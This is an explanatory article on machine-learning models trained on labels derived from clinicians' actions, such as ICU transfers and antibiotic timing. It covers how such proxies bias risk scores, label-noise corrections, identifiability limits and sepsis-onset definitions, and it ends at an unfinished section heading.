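# Training labels taken from human actions, and what models learn from them

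## How a human action becomes a training label

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called a model, learns from examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results, with a label, which is the answer the model should give. During training, the model makes a prediction from the inputs, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Developers then apply the trained model to new cases, where nobody knows the answer yet.

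Often nobody recorded the fact about the world that a model is meant to detect or predict, such as whether a patient was septic at three in the morning, but somebody did record what the staff did about it. That fact is called the state, and an action-derived label is a record of what a person did that developers use in place of the state. Action-derived labels are one kind of proxy label, which is any recorded quantity that stands in for the state during training.

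In *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals*, Jalali, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe a model meant to warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting dangerously worse. Hospital records don't directly record deterioration, so after consulting critical care physicians they chose unplanned transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU) as a proxy. They used transfer records to label about 200,000 admissions to three hospitals over roughly five years. An admission was labelled 1 if it included an unplanned move from ward to ICU and 0 if it did not. They left out routine moves after surgery, because those patients had not deteriorated. The model's inputs were vital signs, laboratory results, fluid balance, medication and past diagnoses, and it recalculated a risk score whenever new data arrived. The system can alert staff when the score crosses a preset threshold.

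The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models for the three hospitals scored above 0.85, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for the rule-based alarm those hospitals were using. A positive case here is a patient who was transferred to the ICU. A patient who deteriorated but was stabilised by the ward team therefore counts as a negative, as does a patient who died on the ward without reaching the ICU, and an alert about either counts as a false alarm.

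### What the score estimates

Write X for the inputs, Y for the state (1 if the patient is deteriorating) and A for the action (1 if staff transfer the patient). The standard probabilistic loss for a yes-or-no label is the log loss. If the model outputs a probability p, the loss is −log p when A = 1 and −log(1 − p) when A = 0. Among patients with identical inputs, let q = P(A=1 | X) be the share whom staff transfer. The average loss over these patients is

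−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches P(A=1 | X), the chance that someone acts on a patient who looks like this in the records. Y appears nowhere in the calculation. (Details of training can shift the scale. Jalali and colleagues trained on all the transferred admissions but only about a quarter of the others, which would roughly quadruple the predicted odds while leaving the order of patients alone.)

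The state comes back in when one splits that probability by whether the patient was in fact deteriorating. Writing A for A = 1:

P(A | X) = P(A | Y=1, X) P(Y=1 | X) + P(A | Y=0, X) P(Y=0 | X).

The hospital wants P(Y=1 | X), the risk of deterioration. The model's output combines that risk with how often staff transfer patients of this kind who are deteriorating and how often they transfer those who are not.

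Suppose that patients on ward 1 with a certain set of readings have a 10% risk of deterioration, and that staff transfer 60% of those who deteriorate and 1% of those who do not. The model learns a score of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.069. On ward 2, patients with the same readings have a 20% risk, but staff prefer to manage patients themselves and transfer only 30% of those who deteriorate, along with 1% of the others. The score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.068. A perfectly trained model that takes the ward as an input, as Jalali and colleagues' model did, therefore gives the two groups almost the same score, although the second group has twice the risk. If the two transfer rates were the same for all patients, and the rate was higher for those who deteriorate, the scores would still rank patients by risk.

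### The parts of an action

Several things have to happen before a patient's decline becomes a 1 in the training table. First, somebody has to check on the patient. In the hospitals that Jalali and colleagues studied, staff took vital signs every one to four hours, so a decline between two rounds could go unseen for a while.

A person's reading of a case depends on the person as well as the patient. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a radiologist says about an X-ray from the radiologist's expert judgement of it. They cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. As far as they know, developers who automate such readings typically do not collect the number of hours the radiologist had worked. The labels therefore reflect the radiologist's fatigue, but the model's inputs do not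 include the variable that would explain it.

After seeing evidence, a person must still decide whether it is strong enough to act on. The strength of evidence a given person requires is called the action threshold, and it varies for reasons that have little to do with physiology. Malycha, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, write that a transfer to the ICU depends on the patient's advance care directives, the clinician's opinion, local rules for escalating care, and the availability of ICU resources.

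That last item is a separate part of the action, the means to act, and here there are good numbers. *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care* covers about 12,400 bedside assessments of ward patients and sorts them by how many critical care beds were free at the time. The patients were equally ill whatever the bed count (mean physiology scores of 15.2, 15.1 and 15.2), and clinicians recommended critical care at much the same rate. What followed was different:

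| Free critical care beds | Critical care recommended | Admitted | Admitted promptly | Median time to critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 37% | 38% | 21% | 3 hours |
| One | 35% | 31% | 15% | 4 hours |
| None | 36% | 25% | 9% | 5 hours |

The illness was the same on full and slack days, and as far as the recommendations show, the threshold was too. Yet a developer who used "admitted" as the label would find a third fewer positives on the full days. The final column concerns the remaining part, the response delay, which is the time between the start of the state and the action. A label taken from the transfer record gives the time of the transfer, but the decline began earlier, at a time nobody logged.

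### Decisions, interventions and by-products

Action-derived labels come in three kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

When the action is a decision, the recorded choice is the label: the manager hired the applicant, the bank approved the loan, the clinic put the referral in the urgent pile. A rejection is also a choice, because somebody considered the applicant and said no. A model trained on such records predicts the choices the institution made in the past. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes those choices as a mixture of institutional policy, priority categories and human discretion, and only part of that mixture concerns the applicant's merits or the patient's needs.

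A triggered intervention is an action that someone took because they noticed a problem, such as a doctor ordering antibiotics, a nurse calling for a transfer, or a safety driver seizing the wheel. The label is 1 if somebody responded and 0 if nobody did. The 0s are harder to interpret, because nothing may have been wrong, the problem may have gone unnoticed, or the person who noticed it may have chosen to wait.

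By-products are records that actions leave in systems built for another purpose. Medical treatment generates a bill, and an arrest generates a police record. A developer then uses the bill to measure illness and the arrest to measure offending. A single figure usually results from several people's actions. Before a bill exists, the patient has to seek care, a doctor has to order it, and somebody has to agree to pay.

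The alternative in each case is a verified label, which someone sets by checking the state itself, whether or not anyone acted. For referrals, specialists could grade every letter against the hospital's written criteria. For deterioration, staff could apply the same physiological test to every patient at fixed times. For illness, a developer could use measurements of health instead of the bill.

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, object to an earlier model that used any ICU transfer as its label, because transfers also reflect clinicians' subjective judgement and conditions such as ICU staffing. They counted a transfer only if the child died, needed intubation or new non-invasive breathing support, or received drugs to support the circulation within 12 hours, and they added children who died on the ward. In their 2023–24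 data, 207 stays met this definition, while another 241 ended in an ICU transfer with no such event. More than half of the transfers were therefore not followed by the deterioration the label is meant to represent. Those transfers weren't necessarily mistakes, since early intensive care may have prevented some of the children from deteriorating. Apart from death, every event in the stricter definition is a treatment that a clinician chose to start. The new label is probably closer to the child's condition, but it still mostly records clinicians' decisions to intervene, with a higher threshold for what counts.

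Part of the trouble is that nobody had agreed on a definition of the deteriorated ward patient. In 2022, Malycha and colleagues were still planning an international process to settle one. They point out that death and cardiac arrest are easy to measure but often come very late, and that cardiac arrest is too rare to train on easily. Even laboratory results can rest on judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a biopsy result is often a pathologist's reading of the tissue, so it verifies a label only to a degree. But if the hospital takes a biopsy from everyone in the study, the pathologist's reading can provide a label that does not depend on who happened to be worried.

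Sometimes another source of information is readily available. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes a model that Pierson and colleagues trained to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, instead of the usual label, a radiologist's grading of arthritis. Changing the label reduced racial disparities in how the X-rays were assessed. Pain and arthritis are different, so the gain came from predicting a different condition as well as from asking a different person.

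### Why developers use them anyway

The transfer records in the opening case already existed, so using them cost almost nothing, whereas verified labels for 200,000 admissions would have cost far more. Each record also included a time, which let Jalali and colleagues calculate how long before the transfer their first alert came.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. The interviewees mostly tried out the data they had until something seemed good enough, whereas textbook measurement starts from a concept and collects data to fit it. They weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, portability to other sites and the resources required, and would swap one target for another if, for example, the first proved too hard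 to predict. Labels taken from human actions tend to do well on all of these criteria except validity. They are probably easier to predict because the staff who acted saw much of the same information that the model receives.

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, looked at where this leads in medicine. They searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that presented decision-support models using the free text in health records, and arrived at ten. In three of the ten the target variable did not match the clinical goal:

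- Abdel-Hafez and colleagues wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's own priority criteria. They trained on past triage categories that did not always follow those criteria. Too few records complied, and relabelling the rest by hand would have taken too much time.
- De Hond and colleagues wanted earlier detection of depression in cancer patients, because clinicians underdiagnose it. Their label was a recorded diagnosis, so the patients whom clinicians had missed went into the training data as "no depression".
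- Fudickar and colleagues wanted to steer people with lower back pain to the best treatment. Their label was the treatment to which clinicians had referred each patient, with no follow-up on whether it helped.

The depression case is the most awkward because the missed patients were the reason for building the tool. All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but carried on because the data could still serve another aim, such as speeding up a process or testing whether an extra source of data improved accuracy. Kernahan and colleagues accept that publishing such attempts is useful, but they found that the short statements of what each model does hid the limitation. For example, the back-pain abstract includes the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments".

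The sample is too small and too narrow to justify applying the three-in-ten rate to medicine as a whole. The reviewers also worked from the published articles without full access to the datasets, so they may have missed problems in the other seven. The review is better evidence of why researchers choose such targets, since the available dataset determined the choice in all three cases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had already warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that this can go wrong, because health data measure both inputs and labels imperfectly, and a model trained on them can reproduce and even magnify the errors.

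### Five ways the target can be wrong

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) sort these problems into five sources of what they call target variable bias, a systematic difference between the outcome decision-makers care about and the version of it in the data. The ward examples are added here for illustration.

| Source | How it arises | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the state | Staff transfer a stable patient as a precaution |
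| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Prompt treatment reverses a decline, and the patient looks low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is on record only for people who received a particular decision | A blood result exists only if a doctor ordered the test |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some groups, which the outcome data then over- or under-represent | Patients who have declined intensive care hardly appear among the transfers |
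| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A nurse's impression at the bedside prompts the transfer and also foretells the collapse |

Measurement error can affect any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision can alter the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it, as is normal in hospitals, courts and welfare offices. They also compound one another. For example, the standard statistical corrections for intervention effects and selective labels no longer fully work when confounding is present.

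Guerdan and colleagues also divide building a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded quantity, or proxy, to represent the state. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that proxy. Testing on held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, examines only the prediction step, because the test set contains the same proxy as the training set and neither contains the state. An AUROC above 0.85 for ICU transfer is therefore evidence that the model can predict transfers, but developers need separate evidence to link transfers to deterioration. They often leave that link unstated. Among the methods that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed for combining human and machine decisions, five assumed that the proxy and the target were the same thing.

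## Why more data does not separate the state from the person's response

Some transfers are mistakes, and so are some failures to transfer. With enough patients, these mistakes can average out so that the model learns the patient's state, but only if staff make them at the same rates for every kind of patient.

### When the mistakes average out

Suppose that staff act on 90% of patients who are ill and on 5% of those who are well, whatever the patient's age, ward or symptoms. This is uniform label noise, meaning label errors whose rate depends only on the true state. (Most papers call it class-conditional or class-dependent noise.) If r is a patient's true risk given the inputs, a model trained on the actions learns

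0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.85r.

A patient with no risk of illness scores 0.05, a patient who is certainly ill scores 0.90, and scores rise in a straight line with risk between them. These scores are wrong as probabilities, but a higher risk always produces a higher score, so a hospital with ten free beds can find the ten patients at highest risk by taking the ten highest scores. More data helps in this case because it brings the learned scores closer to the line.

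Uniform noise does cause problems when a developer applies a cut-off. Many classifiers label a case positive if its score exceeds 0.5. In this example, that score corresponds to a true risk of 0.53, which is close enough. But if staff acted on only 40% of the ill and 1% of the well, no score could exceed 0.40, so the classifier would label nobody ill even though it still ranked patients perfectly.

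Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out two corrections. One changes the loss. Let L1 be the loss for a given prediction if the patient is ill, and L0 the loss if the patient is well. With the 90% and 5% rates, the corrected loss is (0.95 L1 − 0.10 L0)/0.85 when the record shows an action and (0.90 L0 − 0.05 L1)/0.85 when it shows none. Staff act on an ill patient 90% of the time, so for ill patients the corrected loss averages

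0.90 × (0.95 L1 − 0.10 L0)/0.85 + 0.10 × (0.90 L0 − 0.05 L1)/0.85 = L1,

which is what a verified label would have given. The same thing happens for well patients. The other correction keeps the ordinary loss but weights recorded positives and negatives differently, which amounts to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.475, the score of a patient whose true risk is one half.

Random label errors can do little harm. In one test, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels in each class of a small benchmark with two inputs. A standard classifier still got 88.5% of the true labels right, compared with 90.8% when it trained on clean labels.

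Both corrections need the error rates (10% and 5% in the ward example), and the theory assumes that the developer knows them. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead chose the settings that worked best on held-out noisy data, and they found that moderately wrong rates did little damage. A developer can sometimes estimate the rates from the noisy data alone. If some patients are certainly ill and others certainly well, the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The lowest score gives the 5% rate, and the gap between the highest score and 1 gives the 10% rate. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), which covers estimating such rates from noisy samples, assumes like most of this literature that the label depends on the case only through its true class. It cites evidence that this assumption works in practice even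 where error rates may vary between cases. The assumption may well work for average accuracy, but a method that relies on it can still do badly for a group of patients whose illness staff regularly miss.

### Two worlds with the same records

Label noise is case-dependent when the rate of label errors depends on features of the case or of the person acting. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the diagnosis of medical images as the standard example, since some images are harder to read than others. When labels come from actions, the error rate depends on the person's habits, workload and means to act as well as on the difficulty of the case.

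Take two groups of patients, A and B, where B might be patients who have to describe their symptoms in a second language. In both groups 20% are ill. Staff act on 90% of the ill in A but only 45% of the ill in B, and on 5% of the well in both. The action rates are then

A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%
B: 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 13%.

A model that predicts the actions perfectly gives group A an average score of 0.22 and group B 0.13. Anyone who treats the scores as measures of risk will conclude that B is much healthier. The ranking is also less accurate, as it was between the two wards whose staff transferred patients at different rates.

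One could object that the developer would notice. But 13% is also the action rate in a hospital where staff respond equally well to both groups and only 9.4% of B are ill, because 0.90 × 0.094 + 0.05 × 0.906 = 0.13. Other combinations fit too:

| Share of B who are ill | Staff act on the ill | Staff act on the well | Action rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 5% | 13% |
| 9.4% | 90% | 5% | 13% |
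| 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 65% | 0% | 13% |

Data from more patients in group B would give the developer a more precise estimate of the action rate, but no information about which row of the table is true. With 1,000 patients, the measured rate would typically be within about one percentage point of 13%, and with a million, within about 0.03 points.

More detailed records do not help either. Suppose the hospital adds blood results, scans and nursing notes, so that patients in B now have individual risks ranging from near zero to near one. In the world where staff overlook many of B's ill, a patient with risk r scores 0.05 + 0.40r. Now multiply every risk in B by 0.47 and let staff act on 90% of the ill. The score becomes 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.47r, which is the same number. The two worlds agree for every patient, not just on average, so they give any possible set of records the same probability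 and no statistical test can favour one of them. (Spending on care has the same ambiguity, since a low bill can mean good health or poor access.)

Removing group membership from the inputs works only if the remaining inputs contain no information about it, which is unlikely when they include language, address or past use of care. The model would still pass the usual tests on held-out data.

A developer who trains a model on the actions and treats its output as a measure of risk is therefore assuming one row of the table, the one in which staff respond to illness in B as they do in A.

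### Asking several people

Responses from several people may resolve the ambiguity in one person's response. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews this idea for medical tests and judgements, comparing the number of unknown quantities with the number of independent figures in the data. With one observer and one group, there are three unknowns: how common the illness is, how often the observer misses it, and how often the observer reports it when it is absent. The data contain only one independent figure, the share of positives.

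| Data | Unknowns | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| One observer, one group | 3 | 1 |
| One observer, two groups, same error rates in both | 4 | 2 |
| Two observers, one group | 5 | 3 |
| Two observers, two groups, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Three observers, one group | 7 | 7 |

Two observers are enough only if their error rates are the same in both groups, which is in doubt in the example of A and B. Without that assumption, the minimum is three. *InstanT* (2023) likewise finds that three informative labels per case are necessary and sufficient when the noise depends on the case.

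The best-known method for separating the true state from raters' errors comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery, with no record of the correct answers. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority rating. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater errs, then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

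Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three readers who had each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. They did this without knowing which men were affected, but the standard errors on the miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points.

The method requires that, once the true state is fixed, one reader's mistake does not make another's more likely. Walter and Irwig doubted that this often holds, because clinicians with similar training tend to get the same patients wrong. When they do, the method treats their agreement as accuracy and underestimates their error rates.

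In group B, repeated assessments can produce an estimate of illness less than half the true rate of 20%. Suppose staff act on 45% of B's ill because some symptoms are easier for them to recognize. About 47% of the ill have textbook symptoms, and staff act on 90% of them. The other 53% have unusual symptoms and look well to anyone with the usual training, so staff act on only 5% of them. If three members of staff assess every patient separately, their answers will follow exactly the same pattern as if 9.4% of B were ill and everyone caught 90% of them, so Dawid and Skene's method will estimate 9.4%. A hundred assessors with the same training would lead to the same estimate. If each person had instead missed 55% of the ill at random, three assessors would have been enough for the method to find the true rate.

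A proof in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) concerns a related problem, in which each example has several labels and the labels for other categories serve as extra observations. In that problem, three labels are not enough if two of them remain linked after the true value of the third is fixed.

Action records usually have a more basic problem than this one, because they hold only one decision per case. For example, one team decides whether to transfer a patient or leave them on the ward. If a second doctor gives an opinion, they have often read the first doctor's note, so the two opinions are not independent.

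In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model labelling in more detail. In their model, an annotator's chance of giving the correct label depends on how hard the item is, on the annotator's stable tendencies, and on passing circumstances such as fatigue. An extended version also lets annotators hold different ideas of what the correct label is. They applied this approach to 500 language problems in which four annotators had judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two months later, the same annotators had reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

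The results depended heavily on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label, the odds of an error varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When they counted labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more readily than others. Chew and colleagues warn that this could just as easily come from a shared rule of thumb, or from learning the task from the same guidelines, as from a shared and legitimate reading of the text.

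The framework is useful for ward data mainly because it shows what the data lack. Chew and colleagues had four annotators for every item and a second round of judgements, but still caution that the components are confounded when there are few annotators or few repeats. A transfer record has one decision, by one team, on one occasion, so a difficult case, a cautious doctor and a tired doctor all look the same. Using consensus as the standard of truth also means that a mistake everyone makes is counted as correct.

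### Behaviour, goals and errors

The same kind of ambiguity appears more generally when a program tries to work out what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical description of the person's goals. What they call a planner turns those goals into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The program observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

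Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Their one-line proof pairs any chosen reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. They assume the program already has a record of what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add no information.

An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker in which opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he is ahead.

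Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones, and a reader might expect that to rule out the sillier planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations turned out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
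- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

If the correct explanation is changed by reversing both the person's goals and the planner, so that the planner works against every goal, the behaviour stays the same and the description is barely longer. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. A nurse who seldom calls for help for patients in group B might be trying to save them all and missing the signs, or she might be making exactly the calls she wants to make, and the shorter description could easily be the wrong one.

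Some parts of the argument are firmer than others. The first theorem is beyond dispute, though rather trivial. The results on simplicity hold only for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages, because one could always invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence on how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

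Labels are the easier of the two cases, because a good enough test can show whether the patient on the ward is ill, while nobody has a comparable test for what Alice wants.

### What can settle it

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Their result is therefore a reason to supplement the data, and researchers have tried several ways to do so.

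One is known structure. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the assumptions that methods for case-dependent noise had relied on, such as a limit on the error rate or errors that depend only on certain parts of the input. A limit on the error rate narrows the possibilities somewhat. If the hospital were sure that staff act on at least 40% of the ill in B and on 5% of the well, the share of B who are ill would have to lie between 8.4% and 23%. That rules out the row of the table above in which 40% are ill, but leaves both of the worlds the argument began with.

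*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) goes further and splits the inputs into a part that determines the true label and a part that influences the errors. On the ward, one might assume that blood results determine the risk of illness and that group membership affects only how staff respond. Patients in A and B with the same blood results would then have the same risk, so any gap in how often staff act on them would have to come from the staff. This would settle the question, but only because the assumption rules out the possibility that B is healthier. If the same blood results can mean different risks in the two groups, the conclusion is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the action records.

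Assumptions about rationality play the same role in work on goals. A common one is noisy rationality, which assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption can handle random slips but fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A habit of overlooking patients in B would count as evidence that those patients needed less. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or an excessive preference for immediate rewards. This works if the person has those biases and no other important ones.

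Verified labels require far fewer assumptions about the staff. Walter and Irwig mention designs in which researchers obtain error-free classifications for a random subsample. On the ward, an audit of 400 randomly chosen patients from B would be enough to tell 20% from 9.4%, which a million action records could not do.

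## Labels dated by the moment someone intervened

An audit like that can show how many patients in a group were ill, but anyone building an early-warning model also needs to know when each patient became ill. Hospitals record when the patient was treated or transferred instead, so developers usually count backwards from that time.

The developer picks a window, say six hours, and marks every moment within that window before the action as positive and everything earlier as negative. Take two patients on the same ward:

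| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | 10:00 | 22:00 |
| Receives treatment | 11:00 | 07:00 |
| Response delay | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Hours marked positive | 05:00 to 11:00 | 01:00 to 07:00 |

Patient 1 has five healthy hours marked positive. Patient 2 has the first three hours of her illness marked negative.

Some hours before the illness are labelled positive on purpose, because a warning should come early. But to predict who will get worse within six hours, the positive hours should have been 04:00 to 10:00 for patient 1 and 16:00 to 22:00 for patient 2. The first patient's labels are an hour late. The second patient's are nine hours late and don't overlap with the correct ones. The developer of a model that reproduced the labels perfectly could say it gives six-hour warnings for both patients, but it would raise the alarm five hours before patient 1 gets worse and three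 hours after patient 2 does.

If every patient waited equally long, the developer could subtract the delay. When delays differ, changing the window reduces one kind of error but increases another. A 24-hour window labels none of patient 2's ill hours negative, but it labels 15 of her healthy hours and 23 of patient 1's positive.

If the illness starts at time S and the response comes after a delay D, the action happens at S + D. The model learns the probability that S + D falls within the next six hours, given the inputs. Any input that helps predict D is therefore as useful in training as one that helps predict S.

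### Why the clock becomes a useful input

Delays in starting antibiotics depend heavily on the time of day. Ginestra, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Association of time of day with delays in antimicrobial initiation*, studied 1,672 ward patients who developed sepsis in five hospitals. After adjusting for the time since onset, the chance that staff would start antibiotics in a given hour ranged from 3.0% at 7 am to 13.9% at 6 pm. It dipped at both shift changes and fell through the night, from 13.4% at 9 pm to 3.2% at 6 am. The predicted median delay was 3.2 hours for sepsis that began during the day shift and 12.9 hours for sepsis that began at night.

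Suppose two patients have untreated sepsis and identical readings. If the first has a 13% chance of getting antibiotics in each of the next six hours, the chance that treatment starts within six hours is 1 − 0.87⁶, or 57%. If the second has a 4% chance each hour, it is 1 − 0.96⁶, or 22%. A model given the time of day can learn this difference and score the first patient more than twice as high. Both patients need antibiotics, and the one with the lower score will probably wait longer.

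*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) lists time of day among the 97 inputs to eCARTv5, an early-warning score for ward patients that US regulators have cleared. There is a good reason to include it: heart rate and blood pressure follow a daily rhythm, so the same reading can mean different things at 3 am and 3 pm. The most important inputs were physiological or related to breathing support, led by the highest respiratory rate of the past day. But good performance at predicting transfers can't show whether time of day is useful because it reflects the patient's physiology or because it reflects the hospital's routine.

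Staffing has the same effect. If a busy ward responds more slowly, the number of nurses on duty, or anything that varies with it, helps predict when staff will act. Some causes of delay are never recorded. End Sepsis (2026), an advocacy group, summarises research finding that doctors who treated sepsis faster ran tasks in parallel, involved nurses early and felt able to push past hold-ups such as pharmacy delays. Like a radiologist's fatigue, such habits can affect the labels without appearing among the inputs.

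The delays that Ginestra and colleagues measured are approximate. Tran explains in a commentary on the study that they dated onset by the earliest of three events, including the collection of a blood culture and the start of antibiotics. Where the culture came first, the measured delay leaves out the hours before anyone suspected an infection.

A long delay before clinicians intervene also makes an alarm look better. An alarm that sounded at the exact moment each patient got worse would have a lead time of one hour for patient 1 and nine hours for patient 2. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, alarms preceded clinicians' recognition of sepsis by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four sites. The longer leads could reflect earlier alarms or slower recognition by clinicians.

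### How researchers put a time on sepsis

No blood test or scan reliably confirms sepsis or rules it out. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, which describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. When they apply it to old records, they treat doctors' decisions to order cultures and give antibiotics as evidence of infection. They measure organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, clotting and nervous system.

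Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe how they did this for the PhysioNet 2019 challenge, an international competition to predict sepsis from hourly intensive care data. They published labelled records for 40,336 patients. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find the time of suspicion, which is the earlier of the blood culture and the first intravenous antibiotics. If the culture came first, the antibiotic order must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. In both cases the antibiotics must continue for at least 72 hours.
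2. Find the time of organ failure, which is when the SOFA score has risen by two points within 24 hours.
3. Take the earlier of the two times as the onset of sepsis, provided that the organ failure came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion and no more than 12 hours after it.

The challenge then moves the labels six hours earlier, so every hour from six hours before the onset to the end of the record is positive.

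Consider a patient whose SOFA score rises at 20:00 whatever the doctors do. A doctor sends a blood culture at some point, starts antibiotics two hours later and continues them for several days. The labels depend on when the doctor sent the culture:

| Culture sent | Onset under the rule | Labels positive from |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | None | Never |
| 09:00 | 09:00 | 03:00 |
| 14:00 | 14:00 | 08:00 |
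| 07:00 the next day | 20:00 | 14:00 |

The illness is the same in every row, yet the positive labels can begin 17, 12 or 6 hours before the SOFA score rises. In the first row, the doctor acted so early that the organ failure came 13 hours after the culture, which is outside the limit, so the patient counts as never having had sepsis.

The recorded time of organ failure also depends on staff. In the challenge data, most laboratory values changed only about once a day, so failing kidneys might not affect the SOFA score until someone next took blood. The score's points for circulation also depend partly on which drugs a patient is receiving to support blood pressure.

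Other researchers apply Sepsis-3 differently. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* uses the culture and antibiotics only to set a search window, from 48 hours before the first of them to 24 hours after. Onset is the first hour in that window when the SOFA score is at least two points above its starting value. Under this rule, onset for the patient with the 14:00 culture is at 20:00. The two rules give onset times six hours apart for the same records, which is as long as the warning required in the challenge. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* describes retrospective definitions of sepsis as hard to replicate, and differences between rules like these are one reason.

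Some developers date sepsis directly from treatment decisions. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* treats the attending physician's decision to start antibiotics as the onset of sepsis, and its model predicts that onset four hours ahead. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* dates recovery in the same way, ending an episode of sepsis in its hospital data when the antibiotics stop. This second paper also uses the PhysioNet labels unchanged, as does *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well several kinds of neural network predict sepsis up to six hours before the recorded onset.

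Reyna and colleagues scored entries by a measure of clinical usefulness that also depends on the recorded onset time. A positive prediction scored highest six hours before the recorded onset and received no credit more than 12 hours before or three hours after it. They tested the entries in two hospital systems that had supplied training data and in a third that had not. Entries' AUROCs correlated strongly across the three systems (0.94 to 0.97), but their usefulness scores in the third system had almost no correlation with those in the first two (−0.03 and 0.01). Different habits of ordering cultures and antibiotics could explain this result, because they would shift the recorded onset times. A poorly placed cut-off could also explain it, because the cut-off affects the usefulness score but not AUROC. The published comparison does not separate the two explanations.

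### When clinicians would have acted

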